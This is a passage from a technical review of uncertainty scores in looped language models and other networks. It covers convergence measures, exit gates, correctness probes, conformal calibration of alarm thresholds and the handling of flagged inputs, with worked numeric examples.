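|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 0.50, 0.80, 0.95, 0.96 | 0.193, 0.094, 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Undecided | 0.50, 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.001, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.69 |
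| Reversed | 0.95, 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.021, 0.311, 0.335 | 0.50 |

The last divergence identifies the reversed token but, like variance, misses the undecided one. Entropy detects the undecided token, but high entropy is often harmless in ordinary text because many different words could correctly come next.

A further problem is how to combine the values for individual tokens into one score for the whole answer. *LoopCD* (2026) averages the entropy over all tokens of a solution and uses it to study correct and incorrect answers to GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. It also finds a minority of tokens on which the model becomes confident too early and later loops push towards a different prediction. An average would hide such a token. Using the highest value, or the mean of the highest few, would keep it visible but cause more false alarms on long answers.

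A large divergence seldom means that the predicted word has changed. In *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), extra passes mostly altered the relative probabilities of words that already ranked near the top after the first pass, and only occasionally changed the predicted word. A score that counts changes in the predicted word would therefore be zero for most tokens.

Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain why the leading answer stays ahead despite such large changes. Suppose a multiple-choice question has three options with scores of 5, 3 and 0, and later loops change them to 6, 4.5 and 3. All three scores rose by at least 1 point, and that shared rise had no effect on the ranking. The third option gained the most but started too far behind to catch up. The second gained only half a point on the first, which still leads by 1.5.

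Luo and Yu measured how much this matters in Huginn and Ouro, on 32 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. For each completed run, they looked for the earliest loop at which a bound on the remaining changes would have guaranteed the final answer. They compared two bounds, the first of which uses only the size of the changes, after removing any shift common to all options. The second also accounts for which option gained and how far behind it was. This second bound guaranteed the answer earlier, by 22% to 34% of the full depth, or roughly seven to ten of Huginn's 32 passes and more than one of Ouro's four. The calculation needs the finished run, so it can't serve as a stopping rule. The result suggests that a convergence score for multiple-choice questions should compare each change with the top answer's lead, because a change of one point means little when the lead is six.

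### What the exit gate predicts

Ouro's exit gate is a single linear layer that reads the hidden state after each loop and gives a probability $e_t$ of stopping there, provided the model has not stopped already. The probability of leaving at loop $t$ is

$$q_t = e_t \prod_{j<t}(1-e_j)$$

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. If the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 on the first three loops, the exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. The model uses the first loop at which their running total reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, that is the third loop, where the total is 0.84.

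It is tempting to read a late exit as doubt, but the gate's training gives only weak support for this. In the first stage, the gate and the rest of the model learn together, with a term in the loss that encourages the gate to spread its exits over all depths. In the second stage, the other weights stay fixed and the gate learns from the improvement that one more loop brings:

$$I^{(t)} = \max\left(0,\; \mathcal{L}^{(t-1)} - \mathcal{L}^{(t)}\right)$$

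where $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}$ is the loss on the next token after loop $t$. Like the critic that Kallel and colleagues trained, the gate thus learns whether further computation would help, and an ideal gate would stop at once on a wrong answer that more loops could not correct. The halting heads of the small puzzle solvers learn from correct and incorrect answers, so their outputs are much closer to a confidence.

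The gate may not save any computation either. Le and colleagues cite an examination of Ouro's released code, which found that the program ran all four loops regardless of the threshold and used the threshold only to choose which loop's prediction to return. This is convenient for uncertainty estimation because all four distributions are then available with no extra computation beyond decoding them.

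### Convergence of individual tokens

Some tokens take more loops to converge than others. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) measured this in a model of about 135 million parameters, trained with an average of eight loops. The mean divergence between successive outputs fell from 0.39 nats at the second loop to 0.0000085 at the sixteenth. The median token had converged by loop six, but about a tenth of tokens were still changing at loop eight. Spaces converged first and content words last.

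A simple rule that stops each token once its output is stable matched the quality of eight loops while using 4.94 on average. A linear router trained to predict the convergence point needed nearly the full depth. Using these loop counts to measure uncertainty would make content words look more uncertain than spaces even in a perfect answer, because content words converge later. Comparing each token with others of its type would remove some of this effect.

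A token's position in the text is only weakly related to how many passes it needs to converge. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged once its hidden state changes by less than 2% on every later pass. The correlation between a token's position and the number of passes it needed was 0.14, and later tokens sometimes converged in fewer passes than earlier ones.

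Looped models often converge to a cycle of hidden states. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) recorded the hidden state after every layer in four models as they processed 256 GSM8K problems. In three of them (Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to loop), each layer's output approached its own fixed point. If a loop contains layers A, B and C, for example, the state after A becomes almost the same from one pass to the next, but it can remain far from the state after B. The model therefore goes through nearly the same sequence of states on every pass.

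This follows from the definition of a fixed point. If a full pass leaves the state at the end of the loop unchanged, every layer receives the same input on the next pass and produces the same output. A convergence score should therefore compare each layer's output with its own output one loop earlier. Comparing neighbouring layers would show large changes even after the model has converged. Huginn's release also described hidden states that orbit or drift from one pass to the next, but Blayney and colleagues found that the vast majority of tokens reach a fixed point.

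Ouro was the exception, as its states were still drifting after many more loops than the four used in training. Blayney and colleagues trace the difference largely to input injection. In randomly initialised models, most arrangements of the normalisation layers gave stable loops with injection, and none did without it. Ouro has no injection, and its arrangement was unstable even when they added it. The size of the last change in Ouro's hidden state therefore does not settle towards zero, so the divergence between its four trained predictions is a safer measure of uncertainty.

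A looped model's hidden state may converge even as its predictions get worse. Kolokolov (2026), in *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, trained small models with different numbers of loops. When every training step used exactly two loops, running the model for more loops made the direction of its hidden state converge steadily, but its loss rose by 0.5 to 1 nat by the sixth loop. The state was approaching a point that the output layer had not been trained to decode.

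The training schedule also determined how large the changes were. Kolokolov gave each pass after the first a learned weight between 0 and 1. When training sometimes used a single loop, these weights fell to 0.1–0.5, so later passes made only small corrections. When training always used two to four loops, the weights stayed at 0.6–0.9. Two models with similar accuracy can produce changes of very different sizes, so a threshold chosen for one should not be reused for the other.

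### Learned gates against simple rules

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested whether a learned gate chooses stopping points better than rules that need no training. Some of these rules stop the loop when the model is confident, as measured by entropy, the highest probability or the gap between the two highest scores. Others stop it when it has converged, as measured by the divergence $D_t$, the change in the scores or the change in the hidden state.

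Their main task was arithmetic with whole numbers modulo 23, in expressions of up to ten operations, on a four-layer model that can loop six times. They trained one group of models with fixed weights on the losses of the six loops, with more weight on the early ones. A second group learned a gate at the same time, and the gate's exit probabilities served as the weights. The table gives the average number of loops needed to reach three levels of accuracy, over three training runs:

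| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | gap between the two highest scores | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Linear gate | the gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Two-layer gate | the gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

The simple rule performed clearly better, but mainly because the model underneath it was better. To separate these causes, Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked about as well as the simple rules on the model trained with fixed loss weights, but brought no improvement on a model trained jointly with a gate. When a gate also weights the training losses, the loops it rarely selects get little training, and no later stopping rule can recover good predictions from them.

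On this task, confidence was a better basis than convergence for deciding when to stop looping. In one timed comparison, the rule based on the highest probability kept accuracy at 100% with an average of 1.26 loops, while the divergence rule needed 2.32 and the hidden-state rule 5.80. Part of the gap is unavoidable because a convergence rule needs at least two loops to measure any change.

Popescu and colleagues could not alter Ouro's training, but they compared its gate with the best simple rule, chosen on separate data, for two model sizes and six multiple-choice tests. Neither was clearly better. The simple rule was more accurate in five of the twelve cases, used fewer loops in seven and did both in three. The gate was at least as accurate with fewer loops in three others. Most differences in accuracy were below one percentage point. No single rule was best in every case, so someone starting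 on a new task would have to try several.

All of these experiments measure how soon a model can stop without losing accuracy, not how well a rule flags wrong answers.

### Probes that predict a wrong answer

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used probes to predict from the first tokens of Ouro's reasoning whether its finished answer would be correct. Kirin used a 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model that had received additional reinforcement learning, and kept its weights fixed.

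The questions were synthetic logic problems. Each gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The model wrote four answers to each, and Kirin proceeded as follows:

1. Cut each answer after 48 tokens. This was the longest cut at which at least 75% of the training answers had not yet stated a conclusion, and Kirin chose it without looking at which answers were correct.
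2. Discard answers that had already stated a conclusion by that point, and those that never gave a readable one.
3. Record the hidden states after layers 24, 36 and 47 on all four loops and average them over the tokens, which gives 24,576 numbers per answer.
4. Compress these numbers and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the final answer is correct.
5. Test the probe on questions that it had not seen in training.

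On 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, the probability the model gave to the words it wrote, reached 0.515, barely better than guessing.

A probe could achieve this simply by recognising hard questions. On these answers, the length of the proof and of the prompt alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each question to the baseline. The table shows this test beside the others that used the same approach:

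| Test | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence only | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token confidence only | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| GSM8K, with problem features | 0.620 | 0.632 | 0.678 |
| Another Ouro version, with question features | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.709 |

The baseline with question features did as well as the hidden states on the second set. Combining the two added 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, which Kirin calls unresolved. Whether the interval excluded zero depended on an arbitrary detail of how the software split the questions for cross-validation. However, the baseline had an unrealistic advantage because its features included which option was correct.

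The more informative test compares a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The interval is wide, but a larger check on 237 pairs gave a similar 71%. The hidden states therefore hold some information about how a particular attempt is going.

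Much of this signal seems to reflect how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. The same information was largely visible in the text. A simple classifier of word and letter patterns in the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the 73 test pairs correctly, and a fine-tuned language model given the same tokens ranked 72% correctly. A text classifier could therefore do about as well on this task without access to the model's hidden states.

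The within-question comparison was inconclusive elsewhere. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% of 102 pairs correctly on another version of Ouro, but both intervals include 50%, which is chance. The model gets about 95% of its GSM8K answers right, which leaves few errors for the probe to learn from. The positive result comes from one kind of puzzle and one set of weights.

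### Using the probe to decline answers

Kirin also measured how much a probe helps when the model may decline to answer. This probe read all the text before the line that states the final answer. When the program accepted only the 70% of answers with the highest scores, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when it ranked answers by length and token confidence alone. About 32 of the 430 accepted answers were wrong, instead of about 50. The text often states the conclusion before the final line, so this probe partly checks an answer that the model has already given, which is not a problem when the goal is to decide whether to accept a finished answer.

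The early 48-token probe made no measurable difference to this decision once other samples were available. Kirin added the probe to a baseline that used the length and confidence of each finished answer, how many of the other three answers agreed with that answer, and the features of the question. The probe's possible advantage is that it is available sooner, before the program has generated four complete answers.

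Kirin also tried to give more loops to the questions that needed them, using either a probe on the prompt or Ouro's own exit gate to choose the questions, at 19 different compute budgets. Neither method robustly improved on assigning the same loop counts at random, although there were only 50 test questions.

Leakage and position bias had inflated the results of Kirin's earlier paper on this model and of earlier versions of the same work. The leakage arose because each source item produced several examples, and a random split put some in the training data and others in the test data, so the probe was tested on near-copies of its training examples. The position bias arose in tests that compared two answers, where the better one always came first and the scoring model had learned to score the first answer higher. Splitting the data by question and scoring each pair in both orders removed these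 errors. The GSM8K labels were also affected by a 224-token limit, which cut off many solutions that would have been correct. Anyone who trains a probe on several answers per question faces the same risks, and an AUROC measured without splitting the data by question deserves little trust.

### What looping adds to a probe

A separate experiment shows when the information appears. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers from public datasets, where random choice succeeds 28% of the time. Probes at layer 8 succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, which matched the last layers. Probes trained on shuffled labels also scored above chance, at 33% to 42%, and Kirin could not find out why, so the 40% on the first loop may reflect hardly any real signal.

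On the first loop, a probe trained on the last loop worked about as well as one trained on the first, with a small loss at layer 8. Since every loop uses the same weights, the uncertainty information seems to lie along nearly the same direction in each loop and to become stronger over the loops. An engineer could train one probe and follow its score from loop to loop, which isn't generally possible across the layers of an ordinary model.

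Such probes can also work on models without looping. On a larger collection of the same kind, a probe on MiniCPM, an ordinary model with 40 layers, chose the best answer 54.4% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a probe on Ouro. The models differ in training data and much else, so the gap is only weak evidence about the effect of looping.

Ordinary models have a counterpart to the convergence score. Each of their layers adds an update to a running state, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) describes the path of these updates with eleven geometric features per layer. One feature is the distance between the path's start and end divided by its total length. For example, two updates of 3 and 4 units at right angles form a path 7 units long that ends 5 units from its start, giving a ratio of 0.71. Two equal and opposite updates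 give a ratio of zero because the second undoes the first. Other features measure how sharply the path turns and how early it points towards its end.

A logistic regression combines these features with the probability of the chosen answer. Eusebi and colleagues compared it with that probability alone on nine models and five sets of four-option questions. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over every possible acceptance rate. Adding the path features lowered this average in 41 of 45 cases, and it helped most where the probability alone was least useful. For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average fell from 50.5% to 28.7%, while for a Qwen model with 72 billion it fell from 7.3% to 5.3%.

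These results are broader than anything yet measured on the looped models above, and they come from networks that never repeat a layer. Looping is more convenient, though, because the same output layer can produce a complete prediction after every pass without extra training, whereas the path features need labelled errors for each model and task. A fair test would be to compute the divergence between Ouro's four predictions on the same questions and see whether it predicts errors better than the final probability does.

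### Unfamiliar questions

There is little evidence on unfamiliar inputs. Popescu and colleagues tested their arithmetic models on expressions with more than the ten operations used in training. Entropy stayed high for more loops on these longer expressions, and hidden states tended to change more. An alarm needs this behaviour, but they reported no detection score such as an AUROC. They also varied only length, and even familiar expressions converge more slowly when they have more operations. An alarm based on this pattern might therefore detect long expressions but miss short ones of an unfamiliar kind.

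Trained probes can also depend on the kind of question they learned from. When Eusebi and colleagues tested their probe on a dataset left out of training, the path features beat the plain probability in only some cases. The probe relied on different features for different tasks. Errors in judging summaries were associated with large updates in the last quarter of the layers, while errors in reading comprehension were associated with sideways drift near the middle. Kirin's answer-ranking probes failed more clearly when used to predict which of the model's own answers were correct, with AUROCs of 0.35 to 0.48 in a small test on 16 questions.

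Le and colleagues warn that stopping rules may also fail to carry over to inputs of other lengths or complexity, and recommend testing the rules on such inputs without recalibration.

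## Setting the alarm threshold and acting on flagged inputs

An uncertainty score becomes an alarm once someone fixes a threshold and decides what happens to inputs that score above it. The procedure is the same for the variance of three road maps, the divergence between a language model's loops, or a halting value with its sign reversed:

1. Set aside familiar inputs that played no part in training or in choosing settings.
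2. Freeze everything that affects the score, including the weights, the number of passes, the starting state and the way pixel or token values combine into one number.
3. Compute the score of every set-aside input.
4. Choose the tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of familiar inputs that the alarm may flag by mistake.
5. Sort the $N$ scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil$, rounding up. Flag any new input that scores higher.
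6. Run the alarm on fresh familiar inputs to check the false-alarm rate, and on several kinds of shifted inputs to measure how many it catches.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses the rule in step 5 to set an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Here are twenty invented scores from familiar inputs, with those of wrong answers in bold:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, **0.11**, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18, 0.21, 0.24, **0.28**, 0.33, 0.39, **0.47**, 0.58, **0.75**, **1.10**

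For a false-alarm rate of 10%, the position is $0.9 \times 21 = 18.9$, rounded up to 19, so the threshold is 0.75. For 5%, the position is 20 and the threshold is 1.10. For 1%, the position would be 21, but there are only 20 scores, and a rate that low needs at least 99.

This threshold suits an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. If the alarm is meant to catch wrong answers instead, a false alarm means flagging a correct one, so the calculation uses only the fifteen correct answers. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the position is 15 and the threshold is 0.58, the highest score of any correct answer. The alarm then catches two of the five errors.

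Step 6 needs a fair amount of data. If the true false-alarm rate is 5%, a check on 1,000 fresh inputs could easily produce from 36 to 64 false alarms. The shifted inputs should cover the changes that are likely in use, such as haze, another season or another country for a road mapper. Each kind of change should have its own detection rate, because an average could hide one that the alarm never catches.

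### Drawing a risk-coverage curve

A false-alarm rate doesn't tell a user how many mistakes remain among the answers that pass. A risk-coverage curve does. Coverage is the share of answers kept, and risk is the error rate among them. To draw the curve, start with the most certain answer and add the others in order of rising score, computing the risk each time. The twenty scores give these points, among others:

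| Answers kept | Coverage | Highest score kept | Wrong answers kept | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 0.08 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 50% | 0.16 | 1 | 10% |
| 13 | 65% | 0.24 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 16 | 80% | 0.39 | 2 | 12.5% |
| 18 | 90% | 0.58 | 3 | 16.7% |
| 20 | 100% | 1.10 | 5 | 25% |

A user who can accept 15% wrong answers would set the threshold at 0.39 and keep 80% of all answers. A user who can accept none would have to set it below 0.11, where the first wrong answer appears, and would keep only six answers. Excluding a stable wrong answer like this one also means excluding every answer that is less certain.

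The area under the curve summarises it in one number. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) computes it for a finite dataset as the average of the risks at every possible coverage:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most certain answers. Here the area is 0.097. Discarding answers at random would give a flat line at 0.25, and a perfect ordering would give 0.040, so the invented score is much better than chance but far from ideal.

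A threshold read off the curve also fits the noise in the data used to produce it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, therefore chooses a threshold for a target risk and then checks on held-out data that the risk stays below the target. For image segmentation, where an output is rarely entirely right or wrong, *Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk as one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions.

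### Rare problems and false alarms

Even a good alarm is mostly wrong when the inputs it looks for are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and the alarm catches 80% of them while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. It raises 80 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 14% of alarms are real. Other values give very different results:

| Unfamiliar inputs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
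|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 60 | 99 | 38% |
| 1% | 15% | 5% | 15 | 495 | 3% |
| 10% | 80% | 5% | 800 | 450 | 64% |

The AUROC for telling Massachusetts road photographs from RoadTracer ones is 0.67, which implies a detection rate of roughly 15%, the rate in the third row. A reviewer would have to look at 34 alarms to find one unfamiliar photograph.

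Small changes in the false-alarm rate matter a lot when setting the threshold. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested phishing and spam filters and simulated an inbox in which 2% of messages were malicious. Lowering one filter's false-alarm rate from about 0.8% to 0.6% cut false alarms per 10,000 messages from 83 to 58. The share of alarms that were real rose from 71% to 78%, and the filter still caught over 99% of malicious messages.

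### Conformal calibration

The rule in step 5 is a form of conformal calibration, which turns any score into an alarm with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. If nothing distinguishes a new familiar input from the twenty above, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the 19th of the original scores only if it takes one of the top two places, which has a 2/21 chance, or 9.5%. This reasoning doesn't depend on any property of the network, and ties can only lower the chance.

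Software usually expresses this as a p-value. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it as

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{N+1}$$

where $s(x)$ is the new score and the $s_i$ are the calibration scores. A new input with a score of 0.80 has one calibration score above it, so its p-value is 2/21, and an alarm with $\alpha$ at 10% flags it. The p-value is not the probability that the input is familiar. It is only a rank among familiar inputs.

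P-values can also be used to control the share of alarms that are false. Hennhöfer and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, where $\alpha$ is the target share. It then flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. For p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6 and a target of 5%, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so it flags the first three inputs. In a demonstration on spacecraft data with a target of 20%, 18% of the alarms were false and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

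This control requires a large calibration set when anomalies are rare. Flagging 80 of 10,000 inputs with a target of 20% needs p-values of 0.0016 or less, which can't occur with fewer than 624 calibration scores.

#### Limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only false alarms. Random scores would satisfy it without helping to detect anything. Coarse scores also satisfy it but can miss many malicious inputs, as Bista and colleagues found when they prompted GPT-4o to rate messages. The model used only ten different values, and no threshold could separate messages with the same value. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the alarm flagged 0.1% of legitimate messages but caught only 56% of malicious ones. Averaging three varied answers per message gave 105 different values and raised detection to 73%. A pass count is just as coarse, so if a network usually stops after three or four passes, there may be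 no usable threshold near the chosen false-alarm rate.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so the false-alarm rate with any one set may exceed the target. With the twenty scores and $\alpha$ at 10%, there is a 7% chance that the true rate is above 20%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) gives a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Twenty scores are too few for 90%, since even a threshold at the highest score keeps the rate below 10% with a probability of only 88%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 calibration examples. In their tests with a 1% target, the measured rate averaged 0.6% for every size of calibration set, but its standard deviation fell from 0.6 percentage points with 100 examples to 0.2 with 1,000.

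#### Exchangeability

The calculation with 21 places assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration inputs and the new familiar input were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this assumption, but successive video frames don't. Summer and winter photographs also violate it if the calibration set contains only the summer ones.

When familiar inputs shift, the false-alarm rate can rise above or fall below its target. Bista and colleagues calibrated a filter to flag 1% of legitimate messages from one archive, and it flagged 2.1% of those from another. The shift can be in the mix of classes as well as in the appearance of the inputs. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) changed only the proportions of the diagnoses in a test set, and a related conformal guarantee, that the predicted set of labels contains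 the right one, no longer held.

Manipulated inputs violate the assumption more thoroughly, because an attacker chooses them for their effect on the network, for example by searching for one with a low score, instead of drawing them at random. The guarantee for untouched, familiar inputs still holds, but it doesn't cover how many attacks the alarm will catch. An attacker who can add inputs to the calibration set can also distort the false-alarm rate.

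If the shift is known and moderate, weighting can restore the guarantee. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe weighting each calibration score in proportion to how much more common such inputs are in use than in the calibration set. For example, winter photographs would count more if the system will soon be used in winter. Weighting can't help with kinds of input that the calibration set lacks, and errors in the estimated weights weaken the guarantee.

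Exchangeability can also be tested. If it holds, the p-values of fresh familiar inputs should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, with about 10% below 0.1 and 30% below 0.3. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) found too many small p-values among ordinary particle collisions, which revealed a real difference between the calibration data and the data under study.

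For a continuous stream, Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running bet against exchangeability, with a total that starts at 1. In one version, each new p-value $p$ multiplies the total by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a p-value of 1 halves it, and three consecutive p-values of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125. Under ideal conditions, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 without a real change is at most 1%. Those conditions don't strictly hold with a single fixed calibration set, so an alarm is a reason to investigate and recalibrate.

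### Faults in an alarm and how they show

Several common faults leave a visible trace:

| Fault | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The score tracks size or difficulty | Most flagged outputs are long, large or hard, and many are correct | Compare the score with size alone, and set a threshold for each size group |
| The network or the number of passes has changed | The share of flagged inputs jumps or drops after an update | Rescore the calibration set and set a new threshold |
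| An average hides a small bad region | Reviewers find bad patches in images with low scores | Score regions or classes separately |
| Unfamiliar inputs are in the calibration set | The alarm flags fewer clean familiar inputs than $\alpha$ allows | Inspect the highest calibration scores |

Output length is a well-documented source of bias in uncertainty scores. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), a Llama model's average uncertainty per token fell as its translations got longer, although their quality did not depend on length. A single threshold for all translations would therefore flag too many short ones. The quality of summaries and mathematical answers did vary somewhat with length, so removing the whole effect of length from their uncertainty scores would discard some useful information.

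The usual tests may not reveal this fault, because some automatic measures of correctness also depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that answer length, used as an uncertainty score, competed well with actual uncertainty scores when correctness meant word overlap with a reference answer, but came last when another language model judged correctness.

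Thresholds go out of date easily. Extra passes that leave the answer unchanged still lower the variance, and further training made the Tiny Recursive Model halt much earlier. Even separate training runs of the same design can produce scores on different scales. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) trained five versions of a classifier, each with its own confidence correction. It warns that the area under a risk-coverage curve drawn from their pooled predictions can differ noticeably from the average area under the five separate curves.

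Guarino and colleagues tested the effect of averaging uncertainty across pixels in ten comparisons of familiar and unfamiliar images, including tissue samples, lung scans, worms, crops and street scenes. They mapped the uncertainty in each image, mainly with Monte Carlo dropout, and reduced each map to one number in many ways. The plain average over all pixels did about as well as guessing in six comparisons. It did well where the whole image was more uncertain or the unfamiliar objects were large, as with malignant lung nodules.

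Averaging the uncertainty within each predicted class except the background, and then across classes, was among the best methods for detecting unfamiliar images. The best method for finding bad segmentations was to average only the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the network had assigned to objects. Taking the highest average of any small patch often gave results similar to the plain average, but it did better where an unfamiliar organism produced one compact uncertain area. No method was best on every dataset. Guarino and colleagues suggest combining several methods by modelling the values they usually produce on familiar images and flagging unusual combinations.

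Object size also distorts the average uncertainty within a segmented region, because a small object is mostly edge, where uncertainty is high. *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (2026), which outlines the placenta in ultrasound scans, instead measures what fraction of the region stays within an uncertainty limit as that limit is lowered. If 90% of the volume is within a loose limit and 70% is within a tighter one, the confidence is their mean, 0.8, regardless of the organ's size.

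Unfamiliar inputs among the calibration data usually have high scores, so they raise the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that the alarm then goes off too rarely and misses real outliers. Deleting every high score would cause more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows, because familiar inputs can have high scores too.

### Responses to an alarm

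A system can respond to an alarm by withholding the answer, asking a person, switching to a model that uses more compute, or running more passes. Withholding the answer is enough when a missing answer does little harm, as when a design search skips one wing shape among thousands. If people review the flagged inputs, the number of alarms is limited to what they can check. For example, if a team can review 200 images out of 10,000, the threshold has to be set to flag about 2%, even if the team would prefer a different false-alarm rate.

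When alarms are uncommon, the second model can use much more computation than the first, because it runs only on flagged inputs. In the base-rate example, 575 of 10,000 inputs are flagged. If the second model uses 20 times as much computation per input as the first, the total is about 2.2 times that of running the first model alone. The second model should differ from the first in training or design, or it may repeat the same mistakes.

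Different p-values can also trigger different responses. In Bista and colleagues' system, messages with a p-value above 0.10 pass automatically, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The system automatically blocks messages at 0.005 or below, though a person can reverse the block. Under exchangeability, it blocks at most one legitimate message in 200.

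#### When more passes help

More passes help if the network is still approaching a correct answer and its training has made long runs stable. In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained small recurrent networks with 16 passes on easy problems and ran them for up to 128 passes on harder ones. They measured whether small differences between states shrink or grow from pass to pass. A network in which these differences shrink solved 19% of hard Sudokus at 16 passes and 34% with more passes. In an addition task, a network near the borderline between shrinking and growing scored 95% at 32 passes and 5% at 128.

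Much of the difference came from a single term in the training loss, which penalises the size of the last update and so trains the network to stop changing its answer. Without it, the Sudoku network's answers drifted, and it solved only 3% of the hard puzzles. Applying the penalty only at the end of the run may matter, because Dillon's penalty on changes throughout a run lowered the accuracy of a similar model.

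Viakhirev and colleagues also prove that further passes can't change the answer if $R$ is smaller than the margin. $R$ is the total distance the hidden state has yet to travel, and the margin is its distance from the nearest state with a different answer. For example, if the next step has length 0.1 and each later step is half as long as the one before, $R$ is 0.2. If the margin is 0.3, the answer is final, so the system should turn to another model or a person if that answer is wrong.

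Extra passes can make language models worse. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, ran Ouro for six loops instead of the four used in training and measured how well it predicted the next token of a prompt. On mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 58.0%. Its calibration error was 0.087 after the last loop, compared with 0.057 at its best. Versions tuned for reasoning usually predicted best after one or two loops. Huginn, which was trained with varying numbers of passes, improved and then levelled off. These results measure next-token prediction on prompts, so they may not carry over to solving problems.

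Losing a good answer by running too many passes is called "overthinking". *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) traces it to 2022 work that reduced it by supplying the input again on every pass and training the network to continue from intermediate states. The evidence on whether puzzle solvers overthink is mixed. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that a Tiny Recursive Model's accuracy peaked and then fell as passes were added, whereas Krishna and colleagues' models rarely lost a solution in 512 steps.

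The safest way to decide whether to run extra passes on flagged inputs is to test them on held-out flagged inputs and count how many answers they correct and how many they make wrong. The longer run also needs its own threshold. This should be calibrated on familiar inputs that triggered the first alarm and went through the same extra passes, because flagged inputs are not typical of familiar inputs in general.

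### Idempotent Test-Time Training

Another response is to change the network itself. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Idempotent Test-Time Training, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, starts from a network trained like ZigZag, whose second answer should repeat its first. For a flagged input, it adjusts the weights until the two answers agree more closely:

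1. Keep a frozen copy $F$ of the trained network $f$.
2. Compute a first answer from the input and a blank, $y_0 = f(x, 0)$.
3. Give the input and that answer to the frozen copy, which returns $y_1 = F(x, y_0)$.
4. Adjust the weights of $f$ to reduce the distance between $y_0$ and $y_1$. One to three such steps are usually enough.
5. Return the adapted network's answer and restore the original weights before the next input.

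The loss in step 4 is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|F(x, f(x,0)) - f(x,0)\|$$

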